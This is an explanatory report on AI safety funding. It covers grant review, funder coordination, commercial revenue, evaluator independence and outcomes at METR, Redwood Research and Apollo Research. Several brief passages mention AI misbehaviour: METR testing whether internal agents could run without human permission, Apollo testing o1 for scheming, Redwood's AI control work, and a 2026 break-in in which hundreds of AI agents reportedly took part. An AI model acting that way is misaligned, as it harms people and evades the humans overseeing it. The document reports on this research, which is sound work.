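A venture investor has little reason to put more money into a company it has given up on. In at least one of its programmes, by contrast, Coefficient Giving often provides another year of funding at the same level when it decides not to renew a grant, so that the group has time to find other support or close in an orderly way.

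### How well reviewers predict results

AI safety is too young a field for anyone to tell whether these checks pick the right projects. The best evidence on expert review comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research and asks panels of scientists to score proposals.

Li and Agha (2015), in *Big Names or Big Ideas*, studied more than 130,000 NIH grants funded from 1980 to 2008. After controlling for applicants' earlier publications, grants and institutions, they found that a peer-review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 per cent fewer citations, 7 per cent fewer publications and 14 per cent fewer related patents. The reviewers therefore seem to have noticed something in the proposals that the applicants' records did not show.

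Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH Peer Review Percentile Scores Are Poorly Predictive of Grant Productivity*, reanalysed 102,740 NIH grants that had scored in the best 20 per cent and found that the scores were a poor guide to which grants would be productive. This matters because the NIH funds only about one proposal in five, and some of its institutes have funded only about the best tenth, so the hardest choices are between proposals near the top.

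Both findings can be right, because a weak relationship between scores and results is easy to detect across 100,000 grants but almost useless for choosing between two. Kerr and his co-authors found a correlation of 0.1 between venture partners' scores and their returns. At that correlation, if scores and results both followed a bell curve, the proposal with the better score would turn out better only about 53 per cent of the time.

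Reviewers also disagree with one another. Pier and colleagues (2018), in *Low Agreement Among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications*, imitated the NIH's procedure with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. They found no agreement about quality, since two reviewers' scores for the same application differed about as much as scores for different applications. However, all 25 applications had eventually won funding, and the reviewers might have agreed more about a set that included very weak proposals.

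Adding reviewers helps only if their individual scores partly reflect real differences between proposals. If those differences account for a fifth of the variation in individual scores, and the rest is independent error, they account for 43 per cent of the variation when three reviewers' scores are averaged and 75 per cent when twelve are.

Medical research is an imperfect guide to AI safety. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving can spend months on a case and talk to the applicants, which NIH panels don't do, but medical reviewers have decades of results to learn from. The NIH studies also measured publications, citations and patents, and a safety paper could do well on all of these without preventing any harm.

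Some safety grantmakers do not have months to spend evaluating projects. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he worked far more than the required hours as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He still could not investigate all the promising applications properly, so he had to rely heavily on rules of thumb.

If expert review works for AI safety roughly as it does for medicine, grantmakers should trust it to reject bad proposals but be less confident in how it ranks good ones. A funder with ten promising proposals and money for five might learn more by giving all ten a small first grant and renewing the best, if a small grant is enough to show anything. Fang and Casadevall have instead suggested a lottery among the proposals that pass review, which would at least save the time reviewers spend on distinctions they can't reliably make.

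### Funders who wait for one another

A funder that cares about counterfactual impact prefers projects that nobody else will pay for. If several funders think this way, each may wait to see what the others do.

Suppose a project costs $300,000, and two funders each think it is worth $500,000. A funder that pays for it gains $200,000. If it waits and the other funder pays, it gains the full $500,000, but if neither pays, the team gives up. Waiting therefore looks better to a funder that thinks the other is more than 40 per cent likely to pay. If each puts that chance at 50 per cent, both wait, and the project goes unfunded even though both thought it was worth more than its cost. They could avoid this by agreeing in time to pay $150,000 each.

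Some funders also tell applicants to try other funders first. Open Philanthropy told governance applicants that projects costing less than $200,000 a year should ideally get their money from others, such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but that they could still apply if those funders had turned them down. A team that took this literally might spend six to eight months in a Survival and Flourishing Fund round, then wait three weeks for Open Philanthropy to reply to its expression of interest, one to three months for an investigation, and another week or two for approval. The total wait would be eight to twelve months, not including payment processing.

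A sensible team would apply to several funders at once, and a speculation grant might support it while it waits. But a researcher with three months of savings may take another job before the second funder has read her proposal. A shortage of grantmakers lengthens the wait, because a funder that has no time to read a proposal can't tell the others that it isn't interested.

Mowshowitz thinks funders are wrong to insist on being the last resort. If donors pay only for projects that would otherwise collapse, an organisation has a reason to spend its secure money on less important work and tell donors that its best project is about to close. An organisation that protects its best work gets less. He therefore argues that donors should not look only at what one more dollar would do.

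Considering what other donors will do creates a bad incentive, but a donor who ignores it may simply save those donors money. Donors can reduce the problem by looking at an organisation's whole budget instead of the part it says is at risk of losing funding, and by agreeing early on each donor's share.

Several funders now share applications. Open Philanthropy asked governance applicants whether it could pass their proposals to other donors, and said that more than 20 donors were interested. The Survival and Flourishing Fund may show applications to other funders, and the Foresight Institute can send some of its applications to Lightcone Commons if the applicants agree. Sharing saves researchers from filling in more forms, but it doesn't settle who should pay. A funder that knows ten others have seen a proposal may feel less need to fund it.

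### Relying on people they know

When proposals are hard to judge, grantmakers often ask people they trust. A former supervisor may know things that a proposal won't mention, such as that a researcher abandons projects halfway, or that the best ideas in a famous paper came from its least-known author.

Mowshowitz advises donors to use their personal knowledge of researchers. Projects that look good to everybody have probably been funded already, so those still seeking money may include many that other funders examined and rejected. When a donor personally knows a good researcher who lacks funding, a better explanation is that other funders haven't heard of her.

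But networks leave out people who don't know a grantmaker. A talented researcher in Nairobi may never meet the investigators who find most of Coefficient Giving's grantees, or the individuals who approve speculation grants. Formal rules can also make funding harder to get. The Survival and Flourishing Fund cannot support an independent researcher who has no fiscal sponsor, and Open Philanthropy generally preferred that governance researchers work with an established institution.

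Networks also create conflicts of interest. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that its investigators often have close ties to grantees and other funders, and requires them to list relationships and financial interests that could cause problems. In a small field, excluding everyone with a connection might leave nobody who understands the work. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, were both recommenders on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main track in 2025. The institute was recommended for $1.6 million that year, though only $46,000 of that came from the main track.

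Open calls allow people unknown to the funder to apply, and a 300-word form takes them little time to complete. Coefficient Giving used a similar first step, with a 500-word limit, for a 2026 call on preventing engineered pandemics, according to *Coefficient Giving is seeking proposals for biosecurity*. A funder could check whether its calls reach new people by counting the grants that go to applicants none of its staff or advisers had met. It could also hide applicants' names during the first reading, but then it couldn't consider their track records at that stage, and in a field this small readers could often guess who wrote the forms.

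## Whether paying customers improve or bias safety work

A company with paying customers can grow without knowing any grantmakers, and some people in AI safety think more groups should try growing this way. Carol advises founders to ask who benefits from their work and whether any of those people can pay. She suggests taking money from those who can and relying on donations only for work that nobody can pay for.

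### The case for selling early

Carol estimates that a group funded by donations goes 3 to 12 months between fundraising rounds. It learns whether its funders still like its work only when it raises money again, and the funders themselves are often guessing what other people will want in future. A company may hear from its customers within days, because they judge its product by using it. If its tool for catching AI agents' mistakes is too slow, they will complain or stop paying.

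A nonprofit can get some of the same feedback by charging a fee. Manifund would have to close if donors no longer found its platform worth the fee. Carol prefers this test to asking an overworked junior grantmaker to estimate how much good Manifund does.

A research group funded by grants can carry on for years without anyone using its results, as long as it keeps persuading grantmakers that its theory is sound. A company without customers runs out of money, and other founders can learn from its failure. But it may have failed only because it started too early, as could happen to a company that learned to detect deception in AI systems before anyone was ready to buy that.

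Companies can also grow faster because they can reinvest their revenue, sell equity and offer shares to people they want to hire. Carol expects funding for AI safety to grow a hundredfold and doubts that the number of trusted grantmakers can grow as much. One of her colleagues at Manifund adds that founders who sell a company have money and experience they can use to back the next founders, while someone who builds a successful charity has to go back to the grantmakers and hope they agree it succeeded.

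A grantmaker at Longview Philanthropy, replying to Carol, agreed that founders should consider starting companies but thought she had drawn the wrong lesson from the growth in funding. The grantmaker argued that if donations are about to become plentiful, this may be the easiest time ever to start an ambitious nonprofit. Carol was not convinced, because she suspects that grantmakers hold back mainly for fear of funding harmful or low-quality projects, and a bigger budget won't remove that fear. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team more than tripled its grants in a year, so grantmakers can speed up, but that is far less than a hundredfold increase.

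### What a sale is evidence of

A sale is decent evidence that safety work is useful to the buyer, but it doesn't show whether the work makes anyone else safer. Carol calls revenue a useful proxy but acknowledges that companies can make money while harming the world. Critics of safety startups go further and argue that customers want to solve their own problems, so a company that listens to them gets better at solving those and may get no better at preventing a disaster.

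Suppose a company can sell either of two tools that watch a bank's AI agents. The careful monitor raises 200 false alarms a week and misses 5 per cent of serious incidents. The quiet monitor raises 20 a week but misses 30 per cent of serious incidents. Each false alarm wastes $50 of staff time. Without a monitor, the agents would cause four serious incidents a year, each costing the bank $100,000 and other people $1 million.

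| Yearly cost | Careful monitor | Quiet monitor |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, to the bank | $520,000 | $52,000 |
| Missed incidents, to the bank | $20,000 | $120,000 |
| Missed incidents, to other people | $200,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Total | $740,000 | $1,372,000 |

The quiet monitor costs the bank $172,000 a year and the careful one costs it $540,000, so the bank will buy the quiet one if both sell for the same price. But the careful monitor is much better when everyone's losses are counted. A company that started with the careful monitor would hear complaints about false alarms every week, and this quick feedback would lead it to make the wrong change sooner.

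The bank would choose differently if it had to pay for other people's losses. Payment is therefore better evidence of safety when the buyer bears most of the harm. Curve, the cryptocurrency exchange that buys Sequent's proofs, had already been involved in one expensive failure, so it had reason to want proofs that worked.

Sales are also a better test of some kinds of safety work than of others. A tool for stopping dangerous behaviour prevents nothing if no developer will use it, so failing to sell it is a useful warning. But a published report on the same behaviour might persuade a regulator to act even if every developer would have paid to suppress it.

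Grants can bias safety work too. Researchers learn what funders like, and may pursue publications at prestigious conferences because these look good in the next proposal. But a safety funder is trying to reduce risk, and can correct a researcher who has drifted from that goal. A bank that is happy with a monitor that raises few alerts has no reason to correct the developer.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

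The conflict is worst when customers pay to be judged, as a developer does when it hires an evaluator to test its model. Some of the best evidence on the effects of this arrangement comes from factories in western India.

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered plants likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who sent the report to the plant and to the state's pollution regulator. An audit firm could work for the same plant for only three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

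Plants could reportedly buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, often less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors were probably not taking them. The regulator thought the reports too unreliable to use and barely read them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment that covered 473 plants. About half kept the usual system. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

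- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which was enough to cover proper measurements and a small profit.
- They had independent engineers repeat a fifth of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, they paid more for accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

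The researchers also sent the engineers to some plants under the usual system, to check how accurate the auditors' reports were. At those plants, 29 per cent of the audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, presumably because a very clean result would have looked suspicious. In a summary of the research, Duflo and colleagues report that auditors found 7 per cent of plants over the limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, when 59 per cent were.

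Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant had complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. These plants faced the greatest risk from an accurate report because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

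Higher pay alone probably does not explain the result. The new fee was about 21,000 rupees more than plants usually paid, but Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more. An auditor could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing readings, but the repeat measurements made that riskier.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so they could not measure each one's effect separately. They argue that the changes depend on one another. A plant can still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checks the auditor's work, and an auditor chosen by the plant has a reason to seem lenient even when somebody checks some of its readings.

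The auditors in Gujarat had customers, competitors and quick feedback, which is everything that supporters of selling early recommend. From this they learned to file cheap reports that kept their customers out of trouble.

### From factories to AI developers

Duflo and her colleagues warn that their findings may not hold in other industries or countries, but they thought regulators elsewhere could learn from them. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, they took the results to the US Environmental Protection Agency as well as to Indian officials.

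AI evaluators face a similar temptation. If a developer can choose its evaluator, pay it and decide whether to hire it again, an evaluator with a reputation for harsh reports may lose work. There are also far fewer large AI developers than factories in Gujarat, so losing one customer would hurt an evaluator more.

But AI evaluators have more to lose from a dishonest report, because many publish under their own names and other researchers read their work closely. A developer that wants to reassure a sceptical public also gains little from a report people don't believe.

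Bias would be harder to catch in AI safety evaluations than in pollution audits. An engineer can return to a chimney ten days later and measure the same pollutant in the same way, but there is no agreed way to measure how likely a model is to deceive its users. An evaluator could help a customer without falsifying anything, by choosing easier tests or by writing "we found limited evidence of deception" where a stricter colleague would write "the model deceived us in 4 per cent of cases". Another team could repeat the test, but it could not easily prove that the wording was too lenient.

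The other large difference is that plants in Gujarat had to submit audits, and the regulator could fine or close them. Unless a law requires evaluation, a developer that dislikes its assigned evaluator can refuse to take part. An honest report may also change little if nobody penalises a developer for a bad result.

The Gujarat experiment is good evidence that who chooses and pays the auditor affects the audit's results, and that changing this can reduce bias. It doesn't measure how biased paid AI evaluations are, but a cautious version of the Gujarat system could still be worth trying. For example, five developers could each pay $4 million a year into a fund run by an independent body. The body could choose the evaluators for 20 evaluations at $800,000 each and have a second team repeat four of them at the same price, leaving $800,000 for running costs.

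### Taking money from the companies tested

Evaluators currently follow very different rules. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, as in older industries, and says Apollo generally asks for the market rate. Apollo refuses work if the payment depends on the result. It does not take separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and it keeps staff off evaluations of companies in which they have a financial interest.

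These rules prevent a developer from paying extra for a favorable report, but they can't remove the hope of another contract, which was part of the problem in Gujarat. Apollo Research has more reason than most to care about future contracts now that it is a company with investors.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations made or directed by employees of the companies that build the most advanced models. Most of its income comes from donations, and a small part comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

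METR's rule on gifts from AI developers' employees used to be looser. Barnes, who founded METR, explained in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that it was open to gifts from individual employees as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. She also described how independence limited the number of researchers METR could hire, because it had to raise enough money to compete with developers' rising salaries.

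METR accepts free use of the companies' models, which would otherwise be expensive, and it often needs access that it could not buy elsewhere. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows how this access can affect its work. METR examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could run without human knowledge or permission. The companies let it test their most capable internal models and gave it confidential information about how they used and monitored them.

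The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considered an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But until a company had approved the release of its confidential information, it could drop out without anyone being told. Companies could also remove confidential details, and METR mentioned a removal only if it thought the details were highly relevant to its conclusions.

METR admits that its need for good relationships influenced some of these choices. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solid nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It stands by its conclusions, and because it disclosed these compromises, readers can take them into account. Still, refusing a developer's money removes only one of an evaluator's reasons to please that developer. METR remains the more dependent party as long as companies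 can choose whether to give it access.

### Investors and public benefit status

A company also has to satisfy its investors. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) reports that Stella Biderman, who leads the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI, turned down a prominent venture capitalist who promised to raise $100 million for the laboratory if it gave up its charitable status. The sum was more than 30 times its annual budget.

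Foundations had been asking Biderman how they could know she wouldn't "pull an OpenAI". OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later set up a business in which investors could own shares. Giving up charitable status would have confirmed the foundations' fears. Nobody can know whether investors would have changed EleutherAI's research. Remaining a charity did not cut it off from commercial interests, since companies with venture investors have also supported it. But its refusal shows that it valued its charitable status more than a chance at thirty years' worth of its current budget.

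A founder who wants both investors and a public purpose can form a public benefit corporation, but the law does not say how much weight its directors should give to each. Weiss explains in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that directors meet their duty to balance the two if they are well informed, have no personal stake in the decision, and choose something that a person of sound judgement could approve.

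Suppose a public benefit corporation publishes a free safety test and also sells a monitoring product to banks. Its directors decide to drop the test and move its engineers to the product. A court would probably accept this decision if the directors had considered the public purpose and concluded that the company needed the revenue to survive. It would probably also accept a decision to keep the test and earn less. Weiss notes that Delaware has no reported case of shareholders suing to enforce the balance between profit and public purpose.

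Weiss also thinks directors need less protection than founders tend to assume. Directors of an ordinary company can already spend money on safety if they believe it will help the business in the long run, and courts rarely overrule them. Venture investors also seldom sue founders, because other founders might then refuse their money.

Investors have better ways to get what they want. They often have a contractual right to veto important decisions, and they can decline to invest in the next round. Even a director who cares only about the public may give in to them if the alternative is bankruptcy.

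Stronger structures have weaknesses too. Anthropic gave extensive control to a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company, though Weiss argues that outsiders may know too little to overrule founders wisely. OpenAI used to cap its investors' profits, but a cap does little to restrain a large technology company that invested to get early access to the technology. Both arrangements may also scare off investors and staff that a young company needs. A founder worried about investor pressure should probably pay less attention to the company's legal label than to who holds the vetoes and when the money will run out.

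### Paying for results

Donors can also pay for safety work after it succeeds. Someone at Manifund suggests that investors fund new companies at the start, and that large funders later act as the final buyers, paying for whatever work did good. A company would then earn money by satisfying a buyer who wants less risk, which should give it better feedback than selling to a bank that wants fewer alarms.

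A prize is a sum that a funder promises in advance to whoever reaches a stated goal. In 1714 the British government offered up to £20,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude at sea. John Harrison, a clockmaker, solved the problem with an accurate sea clock, but it took him decades, and the officials in charge of the prize had to advance him money while he worked. The main weakness of prizes is that competitors have to pay their own costs until somebody wins, and most never get the money back, so researchers without enough savings to last the contest can't enter.

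Retroactive funding pays for work that has already turned out well, even if nobody set a goal for it. Optimism, a cryptocurrency network, has paid developers this way for free software they had already written. It is difficult to decide what the work achieved. The Manifund proposal concedes that funders would need teams of skilled grantmakers to work out what happened and how to count it. Funders might pay more for a popular tool than for a little-known discovery that prevented a disaster.

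An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy a product once it exists. The Manifund proposal cites Frontier, which the payments company Stripe started to buy carbon removal, and Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that ordered Covid vaccines before anyone knew whether they would work. Operation Warp Speed also paid some companies to develop their vaccines, so it was partly a grant programme. The buyer has to describe the product years in advance, which is hard for safety because it has no unit comparable to doses of vaccine or tonnes of carbon. If a funder promised to buy any lie detector that caught 95 per cent of a model's lies on a particular test, companies might build detectors that worked only on that test.

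All three methods protect the funder from paying for failures, but someone else bears that risk and will want to be paid for it. In the earlier example of a $3 million interpretability tool with a 10 per cent chance of adoption, an investor who wants to triple its money on average would need $90 million if developers adopted the tool, since 10 per cent of $90 million is $9 million. Adoption was worth only $75 million to the funder after allowing for what would have happened anyway, so a $3 million grant would be a much better deal.

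If investors could find a team with a 30 per cent chance of succeeding, a payment of $30 million would be enough, and the funder should be glad to offer it. Payment for results works best when investors are much better than the funder at choosing teams, or when they will accept a low return because they care about safety.

Investors also have to believe that the funder will still want the result when it is finished. When Coefficient Giving closed its forecasting fund, an investor who had spent three years building a forecasting tool in the hope of a reward would have had nobody to sell it to. A signed contract with the money already set aside would be worth more to that investor than a larger sum the funder only hoped to pay.

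## What early grants have led to

Unlike a funder that pays for results, one that pays in advance may wait years to learn what it has bought, and even then it can't observe what would have happened without the grant. Good measurements of the effects of grants don't seem to exist for AI safety, but economists have made them for grants to energy startups and medical scientists.

### Small grants to energy startups

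The US government's Small Business Innovation Research programme gives money to small companies developing new technology. It takes no shares in them and doesn't require matching funds. At the Department of Energy in 2013, a company could win up to $150,000 for about nine months of work to show that its idea was feasible. Winners could then apply for a second grant of up to $1 million, paid over two years.

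Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, used the way the US Department of Energy chooses grant winners to estimate the effect of the grants. Officials rank the applicants in each competition (one was for solar-powered desalination) without knowing how many will get a grant, which a separate office decides. If two companies win, the second- and third-ranked companies are probably much alike, so a large average difference between the winner and the loser in later years, across many such pairs, is probably the result of the grant.

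Howell found that a first grant roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital. *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), an earlier version of the research, reported that this chance rose from 10 to 19 per cent, with most of the effect within two years. The chance that a company had any revenue rose from 52 to 63 per cent. *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019), a later report for the department, estimated that the grant also raised revenue by 15 per cent and the number of employees by 19 per cent.

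At those rates, 100 first grants would cost $15 million, and 19 of the companies would later raise venture capital. Ten would have raised it without a grant, so the grants would produce nine extra venture-backed companies, at about $1.7 million each. A funder that took credit for all 19 would overstate its effect about twofold.

The effect on patents is less certain. One common measure gives more weight to patents that later patents cite. According to the National Academies, Howell estimated in 2017 that the grants led to an increase of at least 30 per cent on this measure, whereas her 2019 report gives about 250 per cent. Both estimates are positive, but a funder couldn't use either to predict the size of the effect.

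### Why the first grant helped

Howell thinks it is unlikely that investors treated the grant as a seal of approval. The officials' rankings did not predict which companies would succeed once she controlled for who won a grant, so a sensible investor would have learned almost nothing from the government's choice. Nearly all of the thirty venture capitalists she interviewed also said the award itself did not impress them.

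She found little or no effect of the $1 million grants on later venture funding. If the cash had simply made the companies worth more, those grants should have done more than the $150,000 ones. She concluded that companies spent the first grant on building and testing prototypes, which let them show investors that their technology worked. Oscilla Power, a Seattle company that wanted to generate electricity from ocean waves, won a first grant in May 2011 to test its generator and mooring lines. It raised $1.6 million from venture investors that November, and its chief executive said the tests had helped.

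Howell reached this explanation largely by ruling out others, because she couldn't see how companies spent the money. If she is right, the department's officials did a lot of good without being able to tell which applicants were best. That is encouraging for safety grantmakers, who have even less reason to trust their rankings but can fund cheap tests that may show them what a proposal can't.

A second, larger grant did less than the first. According to Howell, a first grant led to about 30 extra citation-weighted patents (250 per cent of an average of 12), and a second to about 20. Since the second grant could be almost seven times as large, the first produced roughly ten times as many per dollar. Second grants had no statistically significant effect on revenue or jobs, even though Howell had to use a cruder comparison that probably overstated their effect. Some of the best companies had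 also left by then, as just over half of the first-round winners that had found venture capital never applied for a second grant.

Some companies applied regularly, and seven submitted more than 50 applications each. Each earlier award reduced a new award's effect on patents by 20 per cent. A safety group that has relied on grants for ten years may likewise have become better at winning them than at using them, although it may also be doing work that nobody else will ever fund.

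SBIR grants to clean-energy startups worked best for young companies, and when venture capital was scarce. NYU Stern's *SBIR Grants Boost Successful Outcomes for Clean-Energy Startups* lists hydropower, carbon capture and efficient buildings among the fields that gained most, and reports no measurable effect for coal and natural gas. Investors already understood coal and gas, so a good company in those fields could raise money without a grant.

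### Longer grants to medical scientists

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammals. He put almost all his effort into the third anyway, knowing he would lose his funding if it failed. It worked, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the research that followed.

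Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, asked whether scientists take more of these gambles when failure has milder consequences. They studied biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American nonprofit. The institute chooses people instead of projects, pays them for five years and usually renews at least once. If it drops a scientist, it keeps paying for two more years so the laboratory doesn't have to close. The usual NIH grant paid for a specified project for three to five years and was hard to renew if the project failed.

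The economists compared 69 of the institute's scientists with 348 others who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers, giving more weight to those whose records most resembled the institute's choices. The working paper by Azoulay and colleagues estimates that the institute's scientists published:

- 39 per cent more papers in total;
- 55 per cent more papers among the most cited 5 per cent;
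- 97 per cent more papers among the most cited 1 per cent;
- 35 per cent more "flops", meaning papers that did worse than anything the scientist had published before joining.

The extra flops suggest that the institute did more than pick people who were about to become famous, since such people should have had fewer flops. Its scientists also moved into newer subjects and changed subject more often. When they applied to the NIH for extra money, its reviewers scored their proposals more harshly than other applicants'.

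For safety donors, the timing of the results may matter more than their size. The institute's scientists did no better than the comparison group for three years after their appointment, and pulled ahead only after four or five. The institute seems to have expected this delay, because a scientist's achievements had no clear effect on the first renewal but a large effect on the second. A donor who gave a safety researcher the same freedom and checked after two years would probably see no advantage and might stop the funding. A donor who expects transformative AI within three years would be funding discoveries that arrive too late.

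The institute's scientists also had more money, and they published no more papers per dollar than scientists on NIH grants. Azoulay and colleagues add that the programme takes only exceptional people and uses a lot of eminent reviewers' time, so it might not work as well on a larger scale. Because nobody assigned scientists to the institute at random, its selectors may also have spotted promise that the comparison missed.

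The two studies provide evidence that early money can change what researchers manage to do, and that the form of the grant affects how much, but neither can show that a safety grant makes AI safer. The companies Howell studied all hoped to sell something, and she measured whether they became more successful businesses. In the 2014 version of her study she found no effect on patent citations, which suggests that other companies learned little from the research, but in her later report she found a large effect. The benefit to outsiders is therefore unsettled even for energy. Azoulay and colleagues counted citations, which don't measure whether research prevents accidents.

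### Evaluations: METR, Redwood Research and Apollo Research

The nonprofit evaluator METR began as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that researches how to make AI follow human intentions. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)* records a grant of $1.25 million over two years from Open Philanthropy. The grant supported the whole centre, so only part of it can have gone to evaluations.

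In 2023 Longview Philanthropy recommended $220,000 for the evaluations project itself. Giving What We Can, which advises donors on charities, quotes Longview as reasoning that somebody should test whether models can do extremely dangerous things and, if they can, "require strong guarantees that they won't". Longview had little to go on except the team's strategy and short record. That September the British government's AI taskforce named the project as a partner, and by December the project had been renamed METR and was becoming an independent nonprofit.

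METR's first really large grant came in October 2024. Its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million for a joint project with the research institute RAND, including about $17 million for METR. The Audacious Project brings together large donors, most of whom support work such as school meals and medical research. A reader of Barnes's later fundraising appeal valued the grant because money from such donors would probably not have gone to AI safety otherwise.

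METR later received a $17 million grant, 77 times the size of Longview's $220,000. It is unclear whether Longview's grant led to the larger one, since METR might have reached the larger donors without it.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have worked with METR on trial assessments of the risks from their models. METR takes no money from them. Its one disclosed paying customer is a regulator, the European AI Office, which buys advice on how to assess the risk that people lose control of AI systems.

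METR's most widely used idea may be the "responsible scaling policy", which it described in September 2023. Under such a policy, a developer commits to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. METR says that many developers have since adopted policies built on this idea. No investor would have paid for the months of thinking behind it, because any company can copy a published policy for free. Adopting a policy is much easier than keeping to it, so the number of companies with one is a poor measure of how much safer they are.

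Redwood Research, which had nothing to sell, had far more money at the start. Open Philanthropy gave it four grants totaling $9.42 million in 2021, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given it almost $1.3 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's entry on the group. Open Philanthropy then gave it $10.7 million for 18 months and another $5.3 million in 2023. These grants total about $26.7 million over the group's first few years.

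In its first big project, Redwood tried to train a filter that would reliably stop a story-writing model from describing injuries, as practice for preventing rare but disastrous behaviour in stronger systems. The result was disappointing because people could still find ways past the filter. Redwood moved on and later became known for "AI control", the study of how to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to cause harm, for instance by having a weaker but more trustworthy model check its work.

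OpenAI turned to two outside groups, Redwood and METR, to analyse the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood was by then running on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. According to Fortune, the reports that OpenAI, METR and Redwood published in August found that about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents had taken part in the attack.

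An ordinary security company could probably have worked out how the agents got in. Explaining why hundreds of agents took part requires people who have studied how AI systems misbehave, and in 2021 there was no commercial reason to train such people. Donors paid for five years of preparation, and OpenAI then needed the resulting expertise within days. But one investigation can't justify the more than $60 million in grants, and the case for funding Redwood depends mostly on whether developers use its methods to prevent the next attack.

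Apollo Research reached paying customers fastest. It started in 2023 with donors' money, including the $882,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the British taskforce named it as a partner that autumn. In 2024 it tested OpenAI's o1 model for scheming before release. Investors first funded it about three years after the first donations, once it had become a public benefit corporation. Carol points out that Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant, also began as a nonprofit and, like Apollo, created a company so that it could grow.

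Apollo can sell private tests to developers, but its governance work still depends on donors. Epoch AI, which measures AI progress and makes its figures free for anyone to use, also still needs donors, even though its work has become more useful and more expensive. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists Coefficient Giving grants of $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026.

### Interpretability: free tools, then Goodfire

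Much of the early work on interpretability took place inside Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, so donors can't claim to have created the field. Donors and governments did fund work that researchers outside those companies could use. Open Philanthropy gave EleutherAI $2.6 million, which supported research on open models. In 2024, the US National Science Foundation gave $9 million to a project led by Northeastern University that lets researchers examine the insides of large models without owning the computers needed to run them.

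Goodfire raised its seed round in 2024, and its three venture rounds total $207 million, about 80 times the EleutherAI grant. One of its founders came from Google DeepMind. Lee Sharkey, who had co-founded Apollo Research, joined later and continued his research on splitting a model into simpler working parts. He and his colleagues had published a first version of the method at Apollo, while it was a nonprofit, and published the next at Goodfire.

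A year later, the interpretability team that Apollo's donors had supported was gone. Its research continued at a company in which the donors owned no shares. This was a good outcome for donors who wanted the research to exist, though a bad one for any who wanted credit.

Rakuten, a Japanese internet company and one of Goodfire's early named customers, used Goodfire's methods in 2025 to detect personal information in messages to its AI agents. Detecting this from the model's internal activity can cost much less than having a second large model check every message. Rakuten had a reason to pay for this, because leaking a customer's address would embarrass the company and might break the law.

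Rakuten's problem is also very different from the one that first interested safety donors, which was how to tell whether a very capable model is deceiving its makers. Better tools for finding addresses may help with detecting deception. But Rakuten knows what an address looks like, so it can check whether a tool has found one. A buyer could not easily check a tool for detecting deception, because nobody has a reliable set of examples of a highly capable model lying about its plans. Donors still have reason to pay for that research and for the free software and shared computers that scientists use to do it.

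### Formal verification: governments, then startups

Governments paid for formal verification long before anyone connected it with AI safety. The French research institute Inria developed CompCert, a program that translates programmers' code into a form computers can run and comes with a proof that the translation is faithful. The work was well under way by 2006, and a German company, AbsInt, began selling commercial licences in 2015. Makers of aircraft and other safety-critical machines had a reason to buy, since a translation error could crash a plane even if the original code was correct.

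In the 2010s the US defence research agency DARPA paid for software that attackers could not take over, and tested it on an unmanned helicopter. A team of hackers who started with access to one part of the helicopter's computer could not reach the flight controls. The armed forces, which fly helicopters, were the intended customer from the beginning.

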